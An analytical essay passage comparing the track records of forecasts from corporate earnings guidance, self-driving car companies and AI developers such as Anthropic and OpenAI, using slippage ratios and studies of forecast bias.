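A manager with the same beliefs should give the lowest forecast under the large penalty and the highest under the small one. A listed company about to report its results faces something like the large penalty. The managers of a company merging with a SPAC faced something like the small one, because the merger would be finished long before anyone could check a four-year projection.

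The same reasoning fits guidance from companies with disappointed shareholders. Their managers were already in danger of losing their jobs, so a higher share price now mattered more to them than a reputation for accuracy next year.

### Do listeners correct for the bias?

If listeners always allowed for bias, companies would gain little from it, and a forecaster could assume that market prices or analysts' forecasts already corrected for it. An experiment seemed to show when analysts make this correction. In *When Do Analysts Adjust for Biases in Management Guidance?*, Tan, Libby and Hunton (2010) reported giving 47 experienced analysts a company's guidance and actual earnings for three earlier quarters, in which the guidance was a cent too low on average. The researchers told some analysts to care only about accuracy, and told others that they had a good relationship with the company's managers.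 According to the paper, the first group corrected for the low guidance and the second group didn't.

That result is unreliable. Tan and Libby asked the journal to retract the paper after Bentley University found that Hunton, who had supplied the data, had fabricated data while working there. According to the 2015 retraction notice, nobody can confirm that the data are valid. Retraction Watch had counted 31 retractions of Hunton's papers by June 2015 (*Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding*, 2015).

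Sounder evidence suggests that analysts correct very little. In Ciconte and colleagues' data for 2002–2010, earnings typically came in at the top of the company's range, but analysts kept their own forecasts close to the midpoint. Investors did better, as share prices moved as if managers really expected the top of the range. Prices didn't clearly fall unless even the top was below analysts' existing forecasts.

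Analysts may understand the bias and choose not to correct for it, because they depend on managers for information and their employers may want the company's banking business. Journalists who need interviews with the heads of AI companies have a similar reason not to dwell on missed dates.

Baginski and colleagues found that investors took up to 60 days on average to correct for the bias in guidance issued with current results. They corrected for it much faster when the manager had a history of biased forecasts or when more of the company's investors were sophisticated. The effect of the manager's history is probably the most useful finding for people who forecast AI, because it suggests that keeping a record of each speaker's past forecasts helps.

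Ordinary investors were worse than professionals at correcting for SPAC projections. *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?* (Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar, 2023) covers 480 SPAC deals announced between 2010 and mid-2022. When a company projected faster growth, individuals bought more of its shares in the days around the announcement, and Twitter users mentioned it more. Dambra and colleagues found no reliable sign that institutions bought more. In the year after the merger, shares in the companies with the highest projections did worse than those of similar companies, and investors were more likely to sue these companies for making misleading statements. The companies chose their own projections, so other differences between them could explain part of this.

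### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that says when a capability will arrive is in some ways like a company giving earnings guidance. It knows things that outsiders don't, it gains if people believe it, and it has to keep dealing with many of the same people. But earnings per share is a defined measure that listed companies report every quarter, while "human-level AI" has no agreed unit or quarterly reports. There is also no consensus forecast for a developer to beat, so a developer that arrives slightly early gets no obvious reward for having been cautious.

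There is also far less data. Suppose that a company's forecasts are too high by 3% on average, and that individual errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 10%. The average of n forecasts will then vary by about 10/√n percent. For the bias to be twice that size, we need

3 = 2 × 10/√n

which gives n = 44, or 11 years of quarterly forecasts. Researchers on earnings get round this by pooling thousands of companies. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced AI models, and a forecast of AGI by 2030 will produce one result, if people can agree on what it is.

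For these reasons, we can't use the 16% from small firms or the 116% from SPACs to correct Amodei's or Altman's forecasts. Correcting for a particular speaker requires that speaker's own record. The direction of the bias is more likely to transfer, because it depends on incentives that AI developers share. This suggests a hypothesis of horizon-dependent bias, in which developers give bold dates for distant capabilities and make cautious commitments about things that customers and investors will soon check.

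Some earlier statements fit this pattern. Anthropic's prospectus warned that revenue growth would slow, while Amodei's forecast of Nobel-level AI was bold. But the warning was very safe, because growth was almost certain to slow. Two more years of growth at the third-quarter rate would bring Anthropic's revenue to about $370 billion a quarter. Altman's caveat that OpenAI might fail covered both of its research targets, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI was more cautious about the nearer date.

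Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code doesn't fit a simple rule that near-term forecasts are cautious, because it was bold and its deadline was close. It is easier to explain if caution depends on how much a miss would hurt the forecaster. The wording left room for argument about whether the forecast had failed, and Anthropic wasn't publicly traded, so it had no public share price that could fall when the deadline passed.

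Anthropic's listing in November 2026 should eventually provide a better test. Its first quarter-end as a listed company is 31 December, so nobody can compare guidance it gives as a listed company with a full quarter's results until 2027. The statement Anthropic and OpenAI made about cryptography in early December doesn't help, since it was about discoveries they had already made.

If the hypothesis is right, Anthropic will usually beat its own guidance. If the guidance were unbiased and each quarter were independent, the company would beat it five times in a row only once in 32 tries. But the quarters may not be independent, because if demand for AI keeps growing faster than everyone expects, even honest guidance will be too low every time. A fairer test would compare Anthropic's guidance with forecasts that independent analysts made just before it came out. The hypothesis would gain support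 if the company's guidance were lower than theirs and less accurate, while Amodei's dates for powerful AI stayed earlier than independent forecasters' dates. OpenAI could provide a second test once it goes public. It would count against the hypothesis if either company's guidance regularly turned out to be too high, or if its leaders became as cautious about distant capabilities as they were about next quarter's revenue.

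## How self-driving car companies' forecasts turned out

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison than earnings guidance, because AI developers mostly forecast technology rather than profits. In the 2010s, technology companies and carmakers named dates by which software would do something only people could do, while they were raising money, selling cars and competing for engineers. Nearly all of those dates have now passed.

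Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes but the driver has to watch the road. At Level 3 the driver can look away in some conditions but must take over when the car asks. A Level 4 car needs no driver in certain areas or conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. Many forecasters just said "self-driving", so it isn't always clear which level they meant.

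### Ten forecasts

If a company named only a year, the deadline used here is the last day of that year. For unmet promises, the slippage ratio is based on the time up to 5 December 2026.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, Google, March 2015 | Urmson's 11-year-old son won't need to take a driving test | September 2019 | Driverless taxis open to the public from October 2020, but teenagers still need licences | At least 2.6 |
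| Wang Jing, Baidu, 2015 | Self-driving cars for Chinese consumers | 2020 | Baidu runs driverless taxis instead | At least 2.1 |
| Toyota, October 2015 | A car that drives itself on highways and changes lanes | 2020 | Hands-off highway driving from April 2021, but the driver must watch the road | 1.05, or at least 2.1 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | December 2017 | Owners still have to supervise their cars | At least 5.5 |
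| Ford, August 2016 | Level 4 cars in a ride service, in high volume | 2021 | Ford gave up on Level 4 in 2022 | At least 1.9 |
| Travis Kalanick, Uber, August 2016 | Driverless cars on Uber are "a years thing, not a decade thing" | Unclear | Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, but has offered Waymo's driverless cars in Austin since March 2025 | None |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | September 2021 | Most rides still have human drivers | At least 2.0 |
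| Honda, June 2017 | Drivers can stop watching the road in highway traffic jams | 2020 | On lease in Japan from March 2021 | 1.05 |
| Dan Ammann, GM, November 2017 | Robotaxis in large numbers in dense cities | 2019 | GM's subsidiary Cruise began a small service in 2022, and GM stopped funding it in 2024 | At least 4.3 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Fewer than 2,000 registered in Texas by December 2026 | At least 4.5 |

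The minimum ratios don't rank the speakers by honesty. Ford's is lower than Tesla's only because Ford forecast five years ahead and Musk forecast two. Ford has abandoned its plan, so its true ratio may be much higher.

Several outcomes also depend on what counts as arrival. In 2023 Cruise had hundreds of cars. It was running services in San Francisco, Austin, Houston and other cities, according to Wessling (2024), *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*. On a generous reading, GM had kept its promise by then, with a ratio of about 2.7. Urmson's ratio falls to 1.2 if a public driverless taxi service in one city is enough. Kalanick was arguably right, since Uber's customers could get a driverless car within nine years, although another company had built it.

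Some of the speakers also hedged. In his TED talk *How a driverless car sees the road*, Urmson said only that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen", which is closer to a target than a forecast. Ammann began his claim with "If we continue on our current rate of change", according to The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*. Ford stated an "intent" in its press release, which Electrek reproduced in *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016). The Baidu and Toyota claims come from later articles, which may have left out similar caveats.

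Most of these ten examples appear in articles about failed predictions, which leave out forecasts that came true. For example, the usual lists for 2018 omit Waymo, Google's self-driving company. Brown's *How Elon Musk, Waymo, and Uber All Over-Promised on Autonomous Driving* reported that autumn that Waymo planned to launch a taxi service in Arizona by the end of the year. Waymo did so in December, though with a human driver in each car. Toyota's claim is in Gizmodo's list of failures, but within about three months of the deadline the company began selling something close to what it had predicted.

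Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues provide a better check in *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, because they looked for forecasts whether or not they had failed. They searched four databases for research published between 1990 and September 2022, read 633 articles in full, and found 43 with original forecasts for passenger cars. They also collected major companies' forecasts from the press. None of the forecast dates for mass deployment had been right, whether from companies, governments or researchers, and the companies were the most optimistic. Agrawal and colleagues warn that their sample of company forecasts may be biased, because there were too many to collect them all.

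### Why Honda was nearly on time

Honda said it would bring automated driving to highways in 2020 and let drivers stop watching the road in congestion (Honda 2017, a summary of a speech by its chief executive). Japan's regulator approved Honda's system in November 2020, and the company announced that leasing would begin on 5 March 2021 (Honda 2021). Honda met its forecast if regulatory approval counts as arrival.

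Honda's promise was fairly easy to keep. In a highway traffic jam, the cars all move slowly in the same direction, and there are no pedestrians or junctions. Honda could also leave the rarest and hardest situations to the driver, because the car can hand back control. It hadn't said how many cars it would make, and it planned to build only 100. GM, by contrast, had promised driverless fleets in several of the hardest places to drive.

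McKinsey consultants made a similarly modest forecast in 2017, which Gizmodo calls "remarkably prescient". They expected Level 4 cars within five years, at first only in particular areas, and warned that proving the cars safe could take years. Waymo opened its service to the public about three years later in part of the Phoenix area.

Modest forecasts may do better partly because careful people make them. But in the same speech, Honda also said it would aim for the "technological establishment" of Level 4 in personal cars by around 2025. That could mean a car on sale or a prototype on a test track, so it is hard to say whether Honda missed the date. Its accuracy about traffic jams is therefore weak evidence of its judgement on harder problems.

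### What the speakers had to gain

If commercial bias caused the errors, we would expect the boldest forecasts from companies that needed investors or were already charging customers for the promise of self-driving. Tesla fits this pattern best. It sold a package called Full Self-Driving, which cost $15,000 by early 2023, but buyers still had to supervise the car. According to The Conversation, buyers also accepted that the software was unfinished and took on all the risks.

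Uber and Lyft were losing money and needed investors, and replacing drivers with software offered a route to profit. By spring 2019 Uber's self-driving division was valued at $7.25 billion, according to The Ringer. In its prospectus that March, Lyft forecast that most of its rides would be autonomous by 2029. Zimmer had given the date as 2021 in a 2016 blog post. Lyft had learned a lot in between, but it also had more reason to be careful in a prospectus than in a blog post.

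Carmakers such as GM and Ford had large profits from ordinary cars, but they wanted shareholders to believe that Silicon Valley wouldn't replace them. GM collected about $30,000 on average per car sold, but Ammann told investors that a self-driving car could eventually bring in "several hundred thousands of dollars" over its lifetime, according to Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* (2017). Fortune (2017) quotes him calling the plan "one of the biggest business opportunities of all time".

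Suppliers had less to gain from forecasting an early date. Brown reports that in 2018 the chip designer Arm said real production of fully autonomous cars for consumers could come as late as 2027. That was nine years away, compared with the two to five that carmakers had been talking about, and it now looks far more accurate. But Arm is only one company, and not all suppliers were disinterested. Velodyne, which made laser sensors, had just received $75 million from Ford when Ford announced its 2021 target.

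The order of the forecasts fits a commercial explanation, but the dates are too similar for commercial incentives to account for them fully. Google, Baidu, Toyota, Ford, Lyft and GM all named dates between 2019 and 2021. Google didn't need outside money in 2015, but it was no more cautious than Lyft, which did. The companies may have copied one another's dates, or the same technical progress may have impressed them all.

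People with no self-driving cars to sell were often wrong too. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) cites a 2015 prediction in *The Guardian* that readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020, and one in *Business Insider* that there would be 10 million self-driving cars by that year. Rinehart (2024), in *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*, cites a 2016 World Economic Forum estimate that driverless vehicles would bring $3.1 trillion of benefits to society by 2021. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an academic survey paper, suggested that self-driving technology might replace millions of driving jobs over the coming decade, which ends in about six months.

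These errors don't entirely excuse the companies, because journalists and academics were listening to the companies. Independent forecasters with a reason to be accurate did better, at least on one of Tesla's targets. Kapoor and MacDuffie ran a forecasting tournament in 2016 with 1,530 participants (*Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, 2017). Tesla said it would deliver between 80,000 and 90,000 cars that year. In the spring, participants gave it about an even chance of passing 80,000, and by the autumn only 15% to 25%. Tesla fell slightly short. But at the end of the year the participants also gave China only a 7% chance of selling 500,000 electric vehicles, and it sold 507,000, so doubting ambitious targets isn't always right.

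Kapoor and MacDuffie's four questions about self-driving help explain the optimism. Three resolved in ways that suggested rapid progress, and on the fourth, Google announced its first public testing programme less than four months after the deadline. People who saw the technology up close had even more reason to be impressed. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software team from 2017 to 2022, recalled in 2025 that he had thought the technology was very close after Waymo gave him a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014.

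The forecasts also changed while the incentives didn't, which suggests that much of the optimism was sincere. By 2018 the heads of Waymo, GM, Ford and Aurora were all toning down their claims, according to Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype*, although each still wanted investors to believe in the technology. The clearest case is Urmson, who had hoped while at Google that his son wouldn't need a licence. By 2019 he was running Aurora, a start-up that depended on investors, and he said that driverless cars would spread slowly over the next 30 to 50 years. If money had been the main influence on his forecasts, we would expect them to have become bolder.

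Investors seem to have believed the forecasts too. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimates that self-driving companies and their investors spent about $100 billion over a decade and says that start-ups' valuations fell by 81% in the two years to October 2022.

Shared technical optimism therefore probably explains most of the error in the dates from 2015 to 2017. Commercial interest better explains why companies were more optimistic than researchers and governments, and why Tesla, which had already sold customers the feature, kept naming early dates after its rivals had stopped.

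### Musk's forecasts over ten years

In January 2026, Tesla began giving the public some rides in Austin with no Tesla employee in the car. Counting this as the arrival of self-driving is generous to Musk, because he had usually promised that customers' own cars would drive themselves almost anywhere. Here is how nine of his forecasts compare with that date.

| When he spoke | What he forecast | Deadline | Slippage ratio |
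|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Owners can sleep while the car drives | 2023 | 1.2 |
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | December 2017 | 5 |
| March 2018 | Self-driving in "all modes of driving" | 2019 | 4 |
| February 2019 | Trips with no intervention | 2019 | 8 |
| July 2020 | Basic functionality for Level 5 | 2020 | 12 |
| January 2021 | More reliable than a human driver | 2021 | 5 |
| April 2022 | Neural networks and cameras that match human drivers | 2022 | 5 |
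| May 2023 | Full autonomy | 2023 | 4 |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | 2025 | 1.05 in Texas |

Musk's forecasts about Tesla's self-driving were consistently too optimistic. All nine dates he gave for a driverless Tesla passed without one. At least 24 of his forecasts about Tesla's self-driving between 2013 and 2024 failed, and only two came partly true by their deadlines.

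The size of the error was harder to correct for, because nobody knew the ratios of actual to predicted time until January 2026. By January 2021, Musk's December 2015 promise had already taken about 2.5 times as long as he had predicted. Multiplying his new 11-month forecast by 2.5 gives a date in mid-2023, which was still two and a half years too early. Someone correcting his forecasts the same way in October 2024 would have used much larger ratios and been far too pessimistic.

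Musk's forecast from October 2014 was one of his best, although it looked furthest ahead. Fourteen months later he had moved the date from 2023 to 2017. Between the two forecasts, Tesla had released its driver-assistance feature, Autopilot, for highways. Musk may have changed the date to promote the new feature, or Autopilot's early success may have made the remaining problem look easy to him. Rinehart quotes him telling Fortune in 2015 that self-driving was "a much easier problem than people think it is".

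CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking* argues that Musk believed his forecasts and wasn't lying to raise Tesla's share price. It suggests that he underestimated the problem and was overconfident in his team's method. There is some evidence that he was not entirely honest. Rinehart notes that, according to an engineer's later testimony, Tesla staged a 2016 video of a car apparently driving itself, with Musk's knowledge. But someone can exaggerate a product's present abilities while sincerely expecting it to improve quickly.

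Musk faced few consequences for being wrong. By spring 2017 investors valued Tesla above both Ford and GM, customers kept buying Full Self-Driving, and in 2024 a judge dismissed an investor lawsuit over his forecasts. He said in October 2024 that he tended to be "a little optimistic with time frames", but in April 2025 he predicted that millions of Teslas would be driving fully autonomously in the second half of 2026, which now has less than four weeks left.

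### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary business in some cities. Waymo operates in 15 major US cities and said in October 2026 that it was completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Tesla runs cars without a human supervisor on board in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, though mostly in small parts of them. It still puts a safety driver in every car in the San Francisco Bay Area. Tesla had 1,958 vehicles on Texas's register on 4 December, more than Waymo had there in November, but some of them may not be carrying passengers. Amazon's Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August.

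Chinese companies operate on a similar scale. Baidu, which never delivered the consumer car it promised, said its Apollo Go service peaked at about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in several Chinese cities.

These services are still small next to what the companies forecast. Waymo's 500,000 rides a week come to about 26 million a year, roughly a twentieth of the 500 million a year that Lyft alone was providing in 2019. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) says that earlier predictions tended to be too optimistic. It forecasts that large robotaxi fleets will operate in only a limited number of cities for the next decade, and that most new personal cars will offer driver assistance rather than autonomy until at least 2035.

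But people who treated the missed dates as proof that the technology wouldn't work were also wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* used self-driving in 2023 as an example of how hard it is to match even simple human abilities, just before Waymo grew rapidly. In Scientific American, Steven Shladover, who had studied transport technology for more than 50 years, expected automated trucks and parcel deliveries this decade and thought driverless taxis might appear on a limited basis. He was right that the taxis wouldn't be national soon, but they have become one of the technology's main uses. Shladover also doubted that Tesla could drive safely using only cameras. Tesla now runs camera-only cars without a driver in eight areas, though an estimate from January 2026 put its robotaxis' crash rate at several times that of human drivers.

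### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Regulators can stop a self-driving programme after a single accident. Arizona banned Uber's test cars in March 2018 after one killed a pedestrian, and California suspended Cruise's licence after one of its cars dragged a woman 20 feet. AI developers usually don't need a permit to release a model, although the US government restricted or delayed access to some in the summer of 2026. But regulation explains only part of the delay to self-driving cars, because they weren't ready on the promised dates even in Arizona, which had passed a law to attract the companies.

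Companies also need cars, depots, detailed maps and maintenance staff in every new city. In 2018 a driverless car cost between $500,000 and $1 million to build, according to an industry executive quoted by Brown. When GM closed Cruise's taxi business, it blamed the "considerable time and resources" the business would have needed (GM, 2024). An AI developer with enough computing power can offer a new model to a billion people within days, so Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis is a poor guide to how long AI software takes to spread. Urmson's forecast of a driverless car in one city is a better guide for AI, because it is mainly about what the technology can do.

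Rare cases are the most important difference between a car that gives a good demonstration and one that is ready for use. Karpathy describes progress in self-driving as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. Suppose that each step takes two years and that a car needs to handle 99.999% of situations. After two years it handles 90% and gives an excellent demonstration. An engineer who thinks one more step will be enough says the car will be ready in two years, but it needs four more steps, which take eight years. The slippage ratio is 4, about the same as for many of Musk's forecasts, even though nobody has exaggerated.

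Many uses of AI don't require as much reliability as driverless cars do. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time can be very useful if its user can spot the mistakes, and METR's time horizons require only a 50% success rate. A forecast that AI will draft most of a company's code, with programmers checking it, should therefore slip less than the carmakers' forecasts did. Software that has to work without supervision is more like a driverless car. Karpathy put production code in that group, because a mistake can expose millions of people's personal data.

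## How AI developers' own forecasts have turned out

AI developers have made fewer dated forecasts than the carmakers did, and many of the boldest are for dates still in the future. The best-known forecast whose date has passed is about programming.

### AI writing 90% of code

In March 2025 Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months", and that in 12 months it "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". In September, when the six months were up, he said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff in an interview that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that he meant "many teams", and "not uniformly". Several news articles reported only the first answer.

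Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had talked to Anthropic employees and concluded in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the forecast had probably failed. The answer depends on what we count. These are his estimates for October 2025.

| What we count | Share written by AI |
|---|---|
| Code merged by a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% |
| Code merged by all of Anthropic | Nearer 50% |
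| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that someone runs once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% |

Merged code is code that a team adds to its shared software, and Greenblatt thinks most people have it in mind when they talk about how much code an engineer writes. Counting one-off scripts as well makes a big difference to AI's share of the code, because AI produces so many of them. If a company merges 1 million lines in a month, half of them from AI, and also runs 4 million lines of one-off scripts, 3.9 million of them from AI, then AI wrote 50% of the merged code and 88% of all the code.

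Greenblatt read the forecast charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone with a median of four and a half months, and expected it to come true in 9 to 15 months, a slippage ratio of 2 to 3.3. In January 2026, ten months after the forecast, an Anthropic spokesperson said AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code, which is consistent with Greenblatt's estimate. That month, Amodei wrote only that AI was writing "much of the code" at Anthropic (*The Adolescence of Technology*, 2026). If the forecast was instead about all the world's programmers, and they still write more than a tenth of their own code, the ratio is already at least 4.7.

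Even if the forecast that AI would write 90% of code had been correct, the gain in productivity would have been smaller than that figure suggests. Greenblatt guessed that engineers whose code is 90% AI-written are less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. One reader objected that the gain should be at least fourfold, since engineers are still responsible for the quality of what they merge. But engineers also spend time on design, meetings and checking. If writing code takes 40% of an engineer's week and AI removes 90% of that, the same work takes 64% of the time, so the engineer is about 1/0.64 = 1.6 times as fast. The gain would be fourfold only if writing code had taken about 83% of the week.

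Greenblatt was less concerned about the missed date than about Amodei's failure to say clearly that he had missed it. Forecasters compiling a track record therefore shouldn't rely on speakers' assessments of their own predictions, especially in interviews.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI says it met its target of having an automated research intern by September 2026. It announced this on 6 September, so the slippage ratio is about 1. When OpenAI set the target, Pachocki said of its dates that the company "may be quite wrong about them".

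Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, "wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade". The definition also doesn't set a success rate, so a system that finished only one in ten tasks that take a few days would arguably qualify.

In November OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete tasks from researchers without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the figures.

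| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is rapid improvement, but some of it may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, as OpenAI acknowledged. For example, if agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, increasing the share of easy tasks from 30% to 70% would raise the published success rate from 25% to 45% without any improvement in the agents.

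OpenAI graded its own results for the September figures, using an AI agent to classify them and leaving out cases where the outcome was uncertain. If agents fail more often in those cases, the published success rates are too high.

An agent that usually fails can still save time. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes one. At a 13% success rate, delegating loses 0.2 hours on average (0.13 × 6 − 1 = −0.2). At 35%, it saves 1.1 hours. This may help explain why agent use at OpenAI rose elevenfold, to 5.7 workdays of running time per researcher per day by October.

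The agents are also much better at some kinds of work than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they pass 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). In interviews, OpenAI researchers complained about the agents' poor research judgment and "AI slop". They said that the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

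OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team of ten would be just as happy with six people and the agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (10/6). The question was hypothetical, and people who enjoy a tool may overstate its value.

Outside tests have been less favorable, though they cover only released models. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page listing its publications, the group tried GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models on real tasks from its staff's work in November. None met its standard for an employee. Most people would set a lower standard for an intern, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong.

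A stricter but reasonable definition would require a system to complete at least half of day-long research tasks unaided. OpenAI's agents hadn't met it by October. If their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours keeps rising by about three percentage points a month, they will meet it around March 2027, 17 months after Altman set an 11-month target. The slippage ratio would then be about 1.5, still much better than for most of the self-driving forecasts.

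### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

Anthropic has stated its most famous forecast with three different levels of confidence. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". But the company's blog post about that submission said "we expect" them in late 2026 or early 2027, and attributed this to Amodei's essay, which makes no such claim. People usually quote the blog post's version.

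In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025), Greenblatt tried to make the forecast checkable. Amodei had described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt inferred that such a system could do virtually all AI research without human help, as well as most other remote jobs. If AI obviously can't do these things by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and estimated it at 6%.

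To get earlier checkpoints, Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027, using *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published by a forecasting group. In that scenario, AI of roughly this strength arrives in September 2027, and Greenblatt judged that actual progress was about four months behind it. With that delay, the scenario had about 27 months left to run, but Anthropic's forecast allowed only 16, so the remaining steps had to happen in about 60% of the time. Here is how the resulting steps compare with what had happened by early December 2026. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which is reasonable because the forecast was about AI in general.

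| Due | Greenblatt's step | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI completes most day-long engineering tasks, and engineers are 1.8 times as productive | Late. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of tasks of four to eight hours in October, and its survey implies a gain of about 1.7 |
| June 2026 | AI completes most two-week tasks and usually succeeds at writing production-ready inference software. Engineers are almost 3 times as productive | Apparently not met. OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks |
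| September 2026 | AI completes most tasks that take many months and can do a junior research engineer's job with some management. Engineers are 5 times as productive | Not met on tasks. The evidence on speed is mixed |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | Not met. OpenAI said in November that "humans are still central to AI development" |
| February to March 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research, and then powerful AI arrives | Not due |

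Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Anthropic was therefore well short of automating its engineering, although the share had risen extremely fast.

Greenblatt had expected AI at the end of 2026 to look roughly like the March 2026 step, with engineers about 1.75 times as productive, and OpenAI's data are close to that. Greenblatt mainly argued that Anthropic's forecast needed much faster progress than past trends suggested. Greenblatt also thought that a long tail of skills would be hard to automate, and that AI would have to beat the best engineers, not just good ones. Even making engineers ten times as productive might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, and powerful AI could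 come a year or more after engineering is automated.

Greenblatt's trend line was too cautious. It put the time horizon of the best models at 16 hours by the end of 2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR measured "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Greenblatt had considered the argument that extrapolating from benchmarks might be too conservative because AI had gone from hopeless to decent at long programming tasks in 18 months, and on benchmarks that argument turned out to be right.

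Progress on benchmarks carried over to work inside companies less well than Greenblatt had assumed. Greenblatt guessed that agents' time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, would be half as long on a company's own tasks as on METR's, or about 8 hours when METR measured 16. OpenAI's success rates suggest a time horizon of a little over two hours for its agents. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI counted only unaided successes and METR used different tasks, but the gap is much bigger than the factor of two Greenblatt guessed.

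Anthropic's forecasts look better on measures of speed. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned a claim of fourfold productivity gains, which would have been well ahead of schedule if true. Its guess was that AI progress would double if all AI research work went about five times as fast. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, which by that conversion implies that research work was going nearly five times as fast. This is hard to reconcile with agents that fail most day-long tasks, unless benchmark gains overstate overall progress or the conversion is wrong.

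Anthropic's forecast will probably fail, though it has a few months left and forecasts given a 50% chance should fail half the time. At least one part of what Amodei described has arrived early, since AI now proves unsolved mathematical theorems.

### OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3

In December 2024 Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI researcher, said on a livestream that every available model scored less than 2% on FrontierMath, while o3 could score over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings". Epoch AI later scored the released version at about 10% on a newer set of 290 problems, whereas OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180.

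Unless Epoch AI had replaced many of the old problems, the released model did worse on the problems OpenAI had used, so the different problems don't fully explain the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the larger set included the original problems and the released model had solved the same 45, it would have scored at least 45/290 = 15.5%, even if it had failed every new problem. The 10% that Epoch AI measured is only about 29 correct answers.

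The most likely reasons are that OpenAI had given o3 more computing power and that the released model was different. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. The organisation behind ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which o3 had also done very well in December, said the released model wasn't the one it had tested.

Chen had mentioned the aggressive settings, and OpenAI's December chart included a lower score close to Epoch AI's. The claim was therefore accurate about what OpenAI could do in its laboratory, but misleading to anyone who expected to buy that performance. Epoch AI measured just under 25% for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so customers got the advertised performance about eight months after the announcement.

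### When developers expected too little

OpenAI has also been too pessimistic about mathematics. In November 2025 it wrote that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026, and was "pretty confident" of "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond. On 6 October 2026 it published a large set of proofs by an internal model, including one of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem from 2002 about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard puzzles. This major discovery came 11 months after the forecast, which had allowed about 26 months, so the slippage ratio is 0.4.

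That ratio exaggerates the mistake, because a company that is "pretty confident" of a capability by 2028 must think there is a fair chance it will come earlier. But OpenAI's forecast for 2026 was clearly too low. The company also released the manuscripts hastily. According to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

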